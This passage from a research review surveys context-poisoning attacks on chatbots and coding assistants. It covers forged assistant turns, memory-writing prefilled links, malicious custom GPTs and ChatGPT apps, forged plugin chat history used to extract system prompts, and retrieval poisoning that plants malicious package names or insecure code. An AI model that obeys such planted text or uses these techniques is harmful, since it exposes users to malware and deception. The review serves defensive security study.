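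Slightly altered markers still worked better than plain text, and some markers from one company's model worked on another's. This fits Ye and colleagues' account, in which anything that resembles a role can be enough to suggest that role. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adopt a planted falsehood as fact. They used ten well-established facts, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and the identity of the first US president, in 15-turn conversations. After four turns on the true fact, they introduced a false version in one of five ways. One replaced a real assistant reply with a forged one, and the other four put the falsehood in the user's next message or in text added to it. The table gives the share of the remaining turns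 in which each model affirmed the falsehood.

| How the falsehood arrived | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forged earlier assistant reply | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Argument from a false premise | 0.0% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| Paper that the user cites | 0.0% | 23.5% | 8.0% |
| Text that imitates a verified, system-supplied source | 0.0% | 68.2% | 15.8% |
| Instruction to treat the falsehood as true | 0.0% | 94.0% | 84.2% |

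The forged reply was the least effective method, which is surprising if models simply accept text presented as their own earlier replies. But the test made the forgery easy to reject. It used facts the models had learned well, and their own truthful replies from earlier turns were still in the context. The next message also called the forged claim the model's "very first response", although it was in the fourth reply. A forged reply about something unfamiliar, with nothing in the context to contradict it, might be more effective.

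The 94% figure needs the same caution. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, a follow-up by Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), cites it when explaining the danger of altered history, but the figure comes from an instruction in the current message. According to the original study, a model that follows such an instruction may also be playing along rather than adopting a belief.

Gemini accepted the falsehood far more often from text that looked system-supplied than from a user who cited a paper, although both claimed the backing of an academic journal. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) suggests that models may trust retrieved material because, in training, search results and program outputs are usually more accurate than the user or the model's own knowledge. In 26.1% of the conversations in which Gemini accepted a falsehood, it never returned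 to the truth, and in most of those where it did, it later relapsed.

A model can still sometimes detect that an earlier turn is not its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text in which a model seemed to contradict its usual preference on a trivial question, such as tea or coffee. When asked whether any of its earlier words had been inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of the insertions, depending on the method, with no false alarms. In 28% of trials with a fabricated earlier turn, it returned to its usual answer without identifying the turn as foreign.

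Models rarely use this ability unprompted. Wang and colleagues replaced assistant turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. The models almost never objected, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so explicitly. Models detected the replaced turns mainly when the style seemed wrong, and resisted them mainly when the content conflicted with their preferences. An attacker who imitated the model's style and planted a bland claim would presumably avoid both detection and resistance.

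### From a planted turn to a malicious snippet

These experiments measured unauthorised actions (such as data theft), disallowed answers, abandoned roles, or belief in false statements. None asked a model for a program and checked whether the result was safe, so their success rates cannot show how often planted text produces harmful code.

Suppose a developer wants a program that reads PDF files, and an attacker has planted an earlier assistant turn that names the attacker's package as the standard tool. For the attack to work, that turn must still be in the context when the developer asks for the code, and it must be relevant to the request. The model must then choose the package over better-known ones without detecting anything suspicious. It must also copy the name exactly, since a corrected or misspelt name would probably lead somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

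This attack is in some ways easier than those in the experiments. Wei and colleagues had to overcome refusals, but a model has no reason to refuse a request to read PDF files. The attacker also doesn't need the model to depart from its task. A false recommendation on a web page contains no instruction, so a model could repeat it even if it perceived every role correctly.

In other ways, planting a recommendation is harder than hijacking an agent. The agents in AgentDojo could carry out the attacker's instruction during the same run, but a planted recommendation works only if a user later asks a suitable question and then decides to use the code. Models also have strong prior knowledge of popular packages, and GPT-5.4 Mini, which adopted no falsehoods, shows that a model can keep to its prior knowledge. Giovanny and colleagues found only weak evidence that models are less resistant on obscure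 subjects. The two vulnerable models adopted falsehoods about complex facts just 3 to 4 percentage points more often than falsehoods about simple ones, and the pattern reversed in several subjects.

The closest evidence on code is Munir and colleagues' DeepSeek demonstration, where the attacker's text was a comment in a file. It shows that planted text can change the code a model writes, but it does not show that a forged assistant turn would have the same effect.

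## Ways an outsider can write into someone else's conversation

In most experiments on forged turns, the researchers put the forged text into the conversation themselves. A real attacker needs a feature of the service that will accept the text. The table lists six possibilities.

| Route | Who can write | What the user sees | How long the text lasts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued shared chat | Anyone who can publish a chat | At least the part on the shared page | While it stays in the context | Could plant code; the campaigns described earlier did not rely on it |
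| Custom GPT | Its creator | A normal ChatGPT page | While the GPT is online | Link to a hostile command, with two confirmed intrusions |
| Prefilled link | Whoever made the link | The prompt, if they look | Until the user deletes the saved memory | Attempts at promotion, none known to involve code |
| Connected app | The app's developer | The app's usual answer and perhaps one odd sentence | The rest of the conversation | A hotel search in the wrong city |
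| Forged website-chat history | The visitor, in their own chat | Everything, since the visitor is the attacker | That conversation | A harmless program |
| Customer review | Anyone who can post one | An ordinary answer with unexpected links | While the chatbot's copy of the site includes it | Links about a rival brand |

### Continuing a stranger's chat

Taken literally, poisoning a shared conversation means an attacker prepares a chat, someone else continues it, and the attacker's turns change the answers that person gets. The shared-chat lures didn't have to change any later answers because the command was already on the page.

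When a reader continues a ChatGPT conversation that an attacker shared, the attacker's messages would presumably carry over with genuine role labels and look like the reader's own earlier requests. Checking the history for alterations would not reveal the attack, because nothing would have been forged.

Suppose an attacker publishes a helpful chat about processing invoices. Early in the chat, the attacker writes that their team always uses a particular package, which is malicious, to read PDF files. A reader who likes the plan continues the chat and asks for the finished program. The preference for that package now appears to be the reader's own. A preference is easier to plant than a false fact because the model has no reason to dispute it.

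If the new conversation contains only the turns on the shared page, a careful reader could find the package name before typing anything. If it also contains turns the attacker hid or deleted, the reader would be relying on text they had never seen. In either case, the attacker's text would stop influencing the answers once the conversation became long enough for the service to drop it.

The same concern applies to other shared material. eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* reports that Push Security found the fake outage notice on a separate kind of shared-content page. Anyone who used the page's "Remix with ChatGPT" button would presumably bring a stranger's code into their own conversation, and could then build a larger program from it.

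An attacker would probably still prefer the simple lure, because a poisoned continuation works only if the reader carries on the chat, asks a suitable question and gets the intended answer. A continuation might, however, suit an attacker targeting programmers, who would be suspicious of a stranger's command but less so of an import in code they had requested.

### Custom GPTs built by the attacker

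In late September 2026, Huntress found a custom GPT called "Plus 5.6" on ChatGPT's real website. Keverenge (2026) explains in *Real ChatGPT pages are being abused to deliver malware* that the attackers chose the name to sound like an official OpenAI model. People who searched Google for "chatgpt" could reach it through a sponsored result. According to SC Media's *Malicious ChatGPT Custom GPTs lead to ClickFix attack*, its creator had set it up to give the same reply to any prompt. The reply said that ChatGPT's main domain was having availability problems and offered a link to a "backup domain".

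The link opened a page on Google Sites, a free website builder, that imitated a security check from the internet company Cloudflare. The page told visitors to copy a command and paste it into Windows. The command installed a remote access trojan (RAT), malware that lets an attacker control the computer, watch the screen and record through the microphone. To make the malware harder to detect, the attackers loaded it through a genuine, digitally signed Canon program.

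Help Net Security's *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (2026) quotes Huntress as saying it responded to at least 40 incidents involving the Google Sites domain. Huntress confirmed that two of them came through a custom GPT. The figure of 40 infections in Palmer's *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (2026) therefore refers to the whole campaign. The other victims may have reached the fake check another way, or investigators may have been unable to trace their route.

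OpenAI had removed the first GPT by 25 September, but researchers found a second one two days later. The second was still online when Help Net Security checked it, although it no longer directed people to the fake check. Like the shared chats on claude.ai, these GPTs are easy for the attackers to replace.

The security company Island had already seen a similar operation that ran from May to August 2026. Cybernews reports about 850 "landings" through paid ads, 26 destinations that imitated ChatGPT and 71 Google Ads campaign identifiers. "Landings" suggests visits, but Tom's Guide's *Security researchers discover fake ChatGPT ads that trick you into downloading malware* describes the 850 as ads. Neither article gives the number of infected users. Over three days in August, two custom GPTs gave almost identical replies about high traffic and a backup domain.

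The campaign Island reported installed NetSupport RAT, a remote-control tool that criminals often misuse, while Huntress found different malware. The shared "backup domain" story is not enough to connect the two groups, since a successful pretext is easy to copy.

Visitors to Plus 5.6 were using a live model, so this case is closer to a compromised conversation than a published chat is. But the attacker was the assistant's operator, not a third party, and wrote the hostile message in the place ChatGPT provides for a creator's instructions. As far as the published accounts show, the model correctly identified the source of the message and followed the creator's instructions.

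Better separation of roles would not have helped, because every role was labeled correctly. Preventing the attack would have required detecting that the operator was hostile, either during OpenAI's review of the GPT or when the model received an instruction to send every user to an outside site. The visitor's other ChatGPT conversations were also unaffected unless the visitor ran the command, in which case the malware could have reached far more than their chats.

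### Links that fill in the prompt

Most major chatbots accept a web address that contains a prompt. When someone clicks the link, the chatbot opens in their own account with the attacker's text ready for the model. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Each prompt asked for the expected summary, then told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

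Many assistants have a memory feature, which saves facts and preferences and uses them in later conversations. If the assistant obeyed a planted instruction to save something to memory, one click could influence its answers for weeks. The user could delete the entry in the memory settings, but would first have to suspect that it was there.

A prompt delivered through a link has an advantage over a poisoned web page because it reaches the model as a message from the user, with the user's authority. The attacker doesn't have to imitate the user's role, and a model that has learned to distrust web pages has no obvious reason to distrust the prompt.

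The user's chance of stopping the prompt depends on the service. Microsoft describes the prompt both as running immediately when someone clicks the link and as appearing in the assistant's input box. If the user must press "send", they can read the prompt first. They can also see it by hovering over the link, though few people are likely to inspect a long web address before asking for a summary.

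Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 distinct prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory for promotion, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Every case involved a real business, not a criminal group. Several prompts promoted health or finance sites, one came from a security vendor, and the most aggressive were written to save whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools for website owners, including a package that supplies ready-made buttons.

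These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the text, or whether any later recommendation changed. It says results varied by assistant and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot, its own assistant. The study is good evidence that outsiders try to write to people's saved memories, but weak evidence of how often they succeed.

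None of Microsoft's published examples involves code, but an attacker could use the same method to save a preference for a malicious package. The entry might look ordinary, since programmers often tell assistants which packages they like. It would have no effect until the user asked for a program that could use the package. By then the user would probably have forgotten the button and would see nothing hostile in the new conversation.

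The harm from one success could also be greater. A user who gets a biased recommendation for accounting software has time to compare prices and read reviews, but a hostile package can run its code during installation. Advertisers also have to name themselves, which let Microsoft count 31 companies. An attacker does not, and could use a package name that an investigator would not recognize.

A request to treat a site as trustworthy can affect answers on many subjects, while a package name matters only when someone needs that kind of package. The malicious package must also still be available when the assistant recommends it, so the attack fails if the repository removes the package, even if the memory remains saved. Many programmers also use a separate assistant in their code editor, which may not have access to the chatbot's saved memories.

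Microsoft notes that some of the promoted sites have comment sections or forums, and that an assistant that has saved a site as authoritative may also treat strangers' posts there as reliable. Those posts could contain malicious code, so the company that planted the memory could make a later attack easier without intending to.

### Apps that share a conversation

ChatGPT also lets users connect apps from other companies, such as a hotel-booking service or a calendar. In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) counted 888 apps in May 2026, up from 122 in December 2025. Several apps can take part in one conversation, and the model combines their results. The apps all contribute to the same context, with no barrier between them.

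The most direct way for an app to add text is a standard function that posts a follow-up message to the model. The function has legitimate uses, such as letting a language-learning app ask the model to write a practice sentence after a quiz. The researchers found it in 75 apps, so removing it would break existing products. Removing it would also leave other channels open, because apps have to return results to the model to work.

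To test the danger, the researchers built a malicious app that finds tourist attractions and a harmless one that finds hotels. The user asked the malicious app for viewpoints near Tokyo and got a genuine list. The app also posted a message claiming that the user actually needed to go to Osaka. When the user later asked for hotels, ChatGPT told the hotel app to search in Osaka. The hotel app worked correctly, but a user who noticed the mistake would probably blame that app or ChatGPT.

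In another version, the malicious app sent ChatGPT an instruction to use the hotel app immediately, although the user had not asked for a hotel. The researchers report that both versions worked on all six OpenAI models they tried, the newest being GPT-5.5 Thinking, though they had to reword the message for one model. They ran several conversations for each model but give no success rates, so their results don't show whether the attacks worked almost every time or only occasionally.

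They also found two settings for the follow-up function that OpenAI had not documented. One gave the app's message the priority of a system instruction, and the other hid it from the user. With both, the text could enter the conversation unseen. Without them, the user might notice a harmless-looking closing sentence from the model. The researchers found no published app that used either setting.

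Another undocumented function let an app place a quotation above the user's message box. The user saw only the beginning of a long quotation, but pressing "send" submitted all of it. As with a prefilled link, the user approved the message, but the visible part could be harmless while the rest contained the attacker's instruction.

When the malicious text arrived as structured data in an app's result, GPT-5.5 Thinking received it but resisted every variation the researchers tried. The same model could follow hostile text from another channel, which suggests that the text's form and priority affected whether the model followed it.

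The tests produced no code, but replacing Tokyo with Osaka resembles replacing one package name with another, since both change a single detail and leave an answer that looks normal. The Osaka result makes such an attack more plausible, particularly because the model disregarded a city the user had mentioned earlier. However, the hotel app accepted any city, whereas a model asked for code would also draw on its knowledge of popular packages and whatever it has learned about unsafe ones.

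An attacker would first have to get the app through OpenAI's review and persuade the victim to connect it. The researchers used only their own accounts and never published their apps, so they did not test the review. They argue that the review would be a weak barrier because an app can fetch the text of its messages from the developer's server after approval. The developer could show reviewers a harmless request for a summary and replace it the next day.

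The planted text lasts as long as it stays in the conversation's context. The researchers say ChatGPT might also save it to memory, which would preserve it after the user disconnected the app, but they did not test this. They reported the function and its undocumented settings to OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI classified the report as outside the scope of its bug bounty program, and both settings still worked in May.

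### Chatbots on other companies' websites

Small businesses often add a chatbot to their website with a plugin, a ready-made component that connects the site to a model from a company such as OpenAI. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 of these plugins, found on more than 10,000 websites.

Eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 of the sites, relied on the visitor's browser to send back the conversation so far, and none of them checked whether it was genuine. A visitor could therefore rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies and, in seven of the plugins, add false system instructions. Site owners could not detect the forgery from the plugins' logs.

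The researchers used this flaw to ask 300 live chatbots for their system instructions, which are usually private. A plain request worked on 1% of them, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged assistant message on 55%. This is unusually direct evidence that forged history affects deployed chatbots, not just models in a laboratory.

They then built a simulated shop assistant that sold water bottles and tried to make it write a short Python program. They forged messages in different roles and varied how strictly the shop's instructions limited the assistant. The table shows the average success rates for five OpenAI models, with ten attempts per model in each setting. The Anthropic and Google models did not accept additional system messages.

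| The shop's instructions | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | Ordinary user message |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No strict limits | 98% | 52% | 0% |
| No unrelated tasks | 62% | 22% | 0% |
| No coding | 24% | 0% | 0% |

Kaya and colleagues summarise the advantage of forged history as three- to eightfold, but it varied widely by task. When they tried to make the assistant send a chosen link through a company notification tool, a forged assistant message worked in 48–71% of attempts across all 11 models, depending on the shop's instructions. An ordinary user message worked in 37–38%, so forgery less than doubled the rate. For the coding task on OpenAI's models, ordinary messages never worked, so there is no meaningful ratio.

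The program in the coding result only calculated Fibonacci numbers, a standard programming exercise, so the result falls short of planting a malicious snippet. More importantly, the same person forged the history and received the code. This is direct prompt injection, and its most likely victim is the website owner, who pays for a stranger's use of the model.

An attacker could reach another visitor this way only by altering that visitor's request, perhaps through a separate flaw in the website. Kaya and colleagues left such combined attacks for later research. They are plausible because the two most popular WordPress plugins in the study each had more than ten publicly recorded conventional vulnerabilities.

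A site can prevent the forgery by keeping the history on its own server or by signing it. The makers of the most widely used plugin moved the history to the server within about two months of receiving the researchers' report. Another developer left the flaw in place because some customers' setups depend on editing messages, but added a warning to the log.

An outsider can reach other people through customer reviews even without such a flaw. Fifteen of the plugins could copy text from the website so that the chatbot could answer questions about it, and they did not separate the owner's words from those of the public. The researchers tested 100 online shops that used the most common plugin, without planting anything on the sites. At 13 of them, the chatbot revealed specific details from customers' reviews, so anyone able to post a review could probably put text in front of the model.

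In a simulated shop, researchers added a hostile comment to a product page. It was designed to make the chatbot search the web for a rival brand and show the resulting links when an innocent visitor asked about the product. Across 11 models with loosely worded instructions, the attack worked in 13% of attempts when the comment arrived as a tool result and in 41% when the plugin added it to the system instructions. Seven of the real plugins inserted copied text with system priority, which gave a stranger's review the same standing as the shop's own rules.

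The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, so current rates may differ. Of the study's tests, the review test still comes closest to planting a malicious snippet, because the attacker and the victim were different people and the victim's answer contained links the attacker had influenced. Those links led to information about another company's bottles. To spread malware, an attacker would have to get a hostile page into the search results or make the chatbot copy an address from the review, which the researchers did not try.

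A hostile review can affect every visitor who asks a related question until someone removes it and the plugin updates its copy of the site. The owner may have trouble finding the review because 13 of the 15 plugins recorded the visitor's question and the chatbot's answer but not the text the chatbot retrieved.

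## Poisoned web pages and documents that the chatbot retrieves

A stranger's review could change a shop chatbot's answers because the plugin copied the page into the model's context. Many chatbots do the same on a much larger scale by searching the web or a private collection of documents for each question and giving the model the results. An attacker who can publish or edit a page may therefore influence the answers people get without access to their accounts or conversations.

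### How a passage gets into an answer

When a developer asks for a program that draws a chart, the application turns the request into one or more search queries. A retriever then looks for relevant passages, usually with an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The retriever picks the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the query. A slower model, the re-ranker, may then compare each passage with the query and keep only the best few. The application places the selected passages in the context with the developer's question, and the model writes its answer. A chatbot that searches the web leaves most of the ranking to a search engine, and may receive only a title, an address and a short extract for some results.

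Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, write the process as three steps:

R = Retrieve(q, C, K)
E = Rerank(q, R, k)
y = LLM(q, E)

Here q is the query, C is the collection, R holds the K candidates from the first search, E holds the k passages that reach the model, and y is the answer. An attacker has to win twice. The poisoned passage must get into E, and the model must then use it:

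P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(used | retrieved)

An attack can succeed much more often when a poisoned passage reaches the model than it does across all tasks. Gadey and colleagues tried 50 programming tasks for which they had prepared no poisoned code. In eight of them, the model received passages written for other tasks, and six of those eight answers contained the intended weakness. The attack therefore succeeded in 75% of the tasks where the model received a poisoned passage, but in only 12% of all tasks.

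### Pages that give no orders

A page can poison the context even if it contains no instructions for the model. The convincing help page described earlier is one example, and bad example code can have the same effect.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, compared hidden orders with false statements and fake sources on 13 models. They asked the models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and gave them stored Google results, replacing the top result or the top three with their own pages. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended the attacker's product.

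| What the attacker planted | Average success rate |
|---|---:|
| An order to the model, hidden in the page | 0.3% |
| A false statement, hidden in the same places | 2.4% |
| A false statement in the search extract only | 1.2% |
| One page that imitates an official source | 14.2% |
| Three pages that appear to agree independently | 24.8% |
| A fake authority, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% |

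The hidden order worked in only two of 572 trials. The hidden false statement is the fairest comparison because it used the same visible page and hiding places. On Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model, replacing the order with a false statement raised the success rate from 2.3% to 18.2%. The higher rates further down the table also reflect visible text and additional pages, so removing the order does not explain all of the increase.

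Gemini 3 Flash recommended the attacker's product in 39% of trials with one page supporting it, 55% with two pages from apparently separate sources and 77% with three. Copies of a single source made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the product, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of trials.

GPT-5.4-mini did far worse when the question was about software. Chen and colleagues asked ten questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent, and planted three pages that recommended an add-on they had made up. GPT-5.4-mini gave the exact installation command for it every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave the command, but it also gave no useful answer to any of the ten questions when the search results were clean, so some of its resistance was refusal to answer. Ten questions are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that a model can resist false product claims and still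 pass on a command for software that exists only on the attacker's pages.

### Chatbots that linked to hostile downloads

In May 2026, Microsoft reported a cryptojacking campaign, in which criminals secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The operators built fake download sites for utilities such as HWMonitor and CrystalDiskInfo. These programs are popular with PC enthusiasts, who often own the powerful graphics cards that make mining profitable. Microsoft had linked more than 150 malicious domains to the campaign since March.

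Most of the account concerns manipulated search results, but in April Microsoft also saw reports of chatbots linking to the attackers' domains when users asked where to download such software. The download included the genuine utility and a malicious file, so the user got a working program. The malicious file installed a remote-control tool, which the attackers later used to add the mining software. The miner stopped when the graphics card was busy, so users were less likely to notice it because of a slow game or a noisy fan.

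The evidence about chatbots is weaker than the evidence about the malware. It consists of the reports, an example of a chatbot's answer, and records that mentioned chatbots as a possible source of visitors, from VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files and links. Microsoft says that this part of its account is based on "observed patterns and correlated data sources", and that the example does not indicate a systemic problem with any particular AI service. Microsoft does not say how many victims came from chatbots or how many of the 150 domains appeared in their answers.

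It also doesn't establish that the operators were targeting chatbots. A fake download page only has to claim to be the real one, and the operators were already pushing their sites up the search rankings. The simpler explanation seems to be that a chatbot searching the web picked up the same pages.

### Documentation that recommends the attacker's package

Package names are harder to plant than download links because models tend strongly to suggest the same packages. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) asked two models to complete a line of code that imports a machine-learning package, 100 times each. DeepSeek-v3 chose scikit-learn every time and GPT-4o chose it 98 times. The researchers then tried to override this tendency by poisoning programming documentation.

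They assembled collections of Python, Rust and JavaScript code, along with real programming questions. They used 80% of the questions to prepare the attack and kept the rest for testing, so the attacker knew what people tended to ask but not the exact test questions. To each document they poisoned, they added two pieces of text:

- A string of up to 20 tokens, to win the ranking. A search procedure swapped tokens in and out until the document's embedding moved as close as possible to those of the practice questions. The result is mostly gibberish, which a person skimming scraped code might well ignore.
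- A comment beside the import line, to influence the answer. It recommended the attacker's package as a safer or more capable version of the real one. The researchers had several models draft these comments, translated them into eight languages and kept whichever version worked best on a small model of their own.

Adding the comment changed the document's embedding and could undo the gain in ranking, so the researchers had to adjust the string again.

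The model received ten documents with each test question, and the attack succeeded if the answer imported the chosen package. The table shows some of the results.

| Package the attacker wanted | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-v3 | DeepSeek-r1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented "safe" matplotlib (Python) | 3% | 68% | 10% | 27% | 19% | 26% |
| Invented second version of pandas (Python) | 2% | 36% | 38% | 16% | 20% | 23% |
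| Invented seaborn with "malware" in its name (Python) | 20% | 53% | 47% | 53% | 27% | 27% |
| Known malicious misspelling of requests (Python) | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Known malicious imitation of moment (JavaScript) | 5% | 9% | 12% | 5% | 16% | 14% |
| Known malicious imitation of scraper (Rust) | 29% | 63% | 67% | 65% | 47% | 96% |

The paper's abstract gives success rates of over 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn. Of these six models, only GPT-4o-mini had a success rate above 50% for matplotlib. The rate for seaborn exceeded 50% only under the name that contained "malware". All six models are old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

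Ye, Su and Qian say that known malicious names did poorly because models tend to correct misspellings and may have learned about some malicious packages in training. The result for `requests` fits the first explanation, but every figure for that package is a multiple of 12.5%, which suggests that the test had only eight questions. The evidence for the second explanation is weak. The JavaScript imitation did no worse than the invented JavaScript names, and the retriever found far fewer poisoned documents in that language. The imitation of `scraper`, which the researchers also mark as a real malicious package, had the highest success rate in the study.

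The attack assumes that someone can add documents to the collection and publish a package, but cannot alter existing documents or see inside the system. The main tests gave the attacker an extra advantage, because the researchers tuned their text on the same embedding model that later searched the collection. The attack may fail if the victim uses a different model. When the researchers tried three others, the success rate for pandas on GPT-4o-mini fell from 36% to 30%, 15% and 1%. For scikit-learn, it fell from 45% to 13% on one model and to zero on the other two.

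A more recent test removed the ranking problem. LAP Blog's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* describes a March 2026 experiment with Context Hub, an open-source service that gives coding assistants documentation written by its community. Mickey Shmueli, who develops a competing product, wrote two guides to popular payment and banking services and put a nonexistent package in the installation steps and examples. Claude Haiku added the package to the project in all 80 runs, Claude Sonnet in 35 of 80 and Claude Opus in none. Sonnet sometimes warned about the package but added it anyway.

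These runs measure only whether the assistant used the guide. Shmueli served the guides from his own machine and told the assistant to look up the documentation and follow its setup steps. A real attacker would first have to persuade Context Hub's maintainers to accept the guide, which Shmueli did not try. He also used the guides to try to alter the projects' standing instructions for coding assistants, a method that works on rule files generally.

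### Example code with a weakness built in

Gadey and colleagues poisoned example code so that the model would write a particular weakness into a new program, rather than planting a package. They started with safe functions from a public dataset and removed the protection from each. One function let a user download a log file and checked that the requested file was in the log folder. The researchers replaced that check with an operation that only removes spaces from the ends of the file name, so a visitor could request files elsewhere on the server. They then added a comment falsely stating that the code validated all file paths.

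The researchers made 85 poisoned code examples in Java and C, covering ten kinds of weakness, and mixed them with 12,053 clean ones. Each poisoned example had a matching request from an innocent developer. All 85 reached the model among the top three retrieved passages. The researchers repeated the test with CodeGuarder, a defence that adds relevant security advice to the context.

| Model | Insecure answers, no guidance | Insecure answers, guidance added |
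|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 of 85 | 34 of 85 |
| Code Llama 13B | 79 of 85 | 60 of 85 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 of 85 | 51 of 85 |

Some of the insecure answers would have appeared without an attacker. When the collection contained the safe versions of the functions, Code Llama still wrote code with the weakness in 25 of 85 cases, so the poisoning accounts for perhaps 54 of its 79 insecure answers. The researchers did not report this baseline for the other two models.

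Removing the false comments hardly weakened the attack on Code Llama, which succeeded in 77 cases instead of 79. The model was mostly copying the structure of the code it had received. A defence that looked for suspicious claims or commands would have found none in the examples without the false comments.

Another model, GLM-5.1, classified the answers as secure or insecure. It marked 68 of Qwen's 85 answers as insecure, while a smaller judge model marked all 85, so the exact totals depend on the judge. The three models that wrote the code are small enough to run on a laptop, and a leading commercial model might restore the missing check.

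The attacker in this study needs no access to the victim's system. They publish the bad example in a public repository or dataset and wait for the victim to import it. They have to anticipate the task, but not its wording. When the researchers rephrased all the requests, every poisoned example still reached the model, and 78 of the 85 attacks on Code Llama succeeded. Success fell to six attacks in 50 only when the tasks themselves were unfamiliar.

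### Package names that models invent by themselves

Models sometimes invent package names with no attacker involved. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers such a name and waits for a developer to install the package.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, counted the invented package names in 199,840 answers from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the model, 3.63–5.02% of the packages mentioned did not exist, and 2.15–3.39% of answers contained at least one invented name. These figures, from November 2026, replace higher ones from earlier versions of the study, which had counted some correct import names as invented and used outdated package lists. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' chatbots.

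Within about six months, people had registered only 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, and at least one of the packages contained malware. Researchers or people protecting the names may have registered some of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the repositories removed it.

A slopsquatter has to accept whatever names the models produce. Even the 104 shared names averaged only about 26 mentions each in nearly 200,000 answers. An attacker who poisons documentation chooses both the name and the subject. In the most successful matplotlib test in *ImportSnare*, the chosen name appeared in two-thirds of the relevant answers. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Churilov asked about many subjects and *ImportSnare* tested each name only on suitable questions. The difference is still large enough to explain why an attacker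 might bother to poison a page.

Models guess much more often when the user leaves out part of a name. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) examined requests to copy a project from GitHub, where an address includes both the owner's name and the project's. Users tend to remember only the project's name. Models gave the wrong owner for 92% of recent popular projects, and coding assistants ran commands containing some of these mistakes. An attacker who had already registered the wrong owner's name could supply the files. The rate is so high partly because a new project may be missing from the model's training data. A search could provide the missing information if its results were reliable.

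Churilov did not test models with access to search. Looking up a package before recommending it would probably remove many invented names, but it would also expose the model to poisoned pages.

### Whether this works on the open web

A collection of 12,000 code examples is tiny compared with the web, where a poisoned page has to compete with official documentation and years of forum posts. Ye, Su and Qian acknowledge that real collections are orders of magnitude larger than theirs and that re-ranking may weaken their attack. They argue that success does not fall in proportion to the collection's size, because it depends on whether a poisoned document reaches the top ten results. In their matplotlib test, the attack began to work when poisoned documents made up 3% of those about the library, or 0.01% of the whole collection. This result partly supports their argument, but search engines also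 rank pages by a site's reputation, and a string tuned to one embedding model would probably do little to raise a page's rank on Google.

An attacker may not have to outrank other pages, however, if the public can write on a page that already ranks well. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents that run many searches and write a report. Pages that the public can write on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, made up 17–23% of the addresses the agents retrieved, and the agents repeatedly retrieved the same few pages for different questions. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

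The researchers then added as few as 13 words promoting a made-up product or business to the search extract for one of these recurring pages. The search returned the page in 57–76% of runs on its topic, and when it did, the report named the promoted product or business in 38–51% of cases. Multiplying these ranges suggests that the attack succeeds in between a fifth and two-fifths of runs on the topic. The attack also worked when the agents read whole Reddit threads in which the added text made up no more than 4% of the words.

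This is the best answer to the objection about size, because the searches ran on the real web and only the added words were artificial. But Zhang and colleagues added those words to the search results just before the agent received them, so the words didn't have to get past a moderator or be selected by a search engine for its extract. They could not test the attack on commercial services without poisoning live pages, though they found that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports led to pages of the same kind. After early publicity about the work, several online communities said that people had been posting material meant to influence chatbots' answers, and changed their moderation.

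None of that material was code, and the way models tend to choose packages would probably make a package harder to promote than a restaurant. The attack would presumably work best on questions about new or obscure software, because the model's training data would contain little about it and few other pages would cover it.

The evidence from live chatbots concerns links. Besides Microsoft's case, Inside Retail's *ChatGPT is reportedly sending shoppers to scam sites* relays a warning from the security company ESET that ChatGPT's search results had sent people to sites already identified as unsafe. The sites included fake shops and imitation login pages, and some results linked to malicious code. The article doesn't report how often this happened or how many of the sites' owners had tried to attract chatbots. It does suggest that hostile pages can get into a chatbot's live search results without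 researchers putting them there, even after someone has flagged them.

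## Instructions hidden in code and project files

A coding assistant can read a stranger's text without searching the web. Much of what it reads is already in the developer's project, including copied functions, other people's packages and settings files from public sites. Instructions are easy to hide in code because programmers write comments in ordinary language, often as reminders of work still to do.

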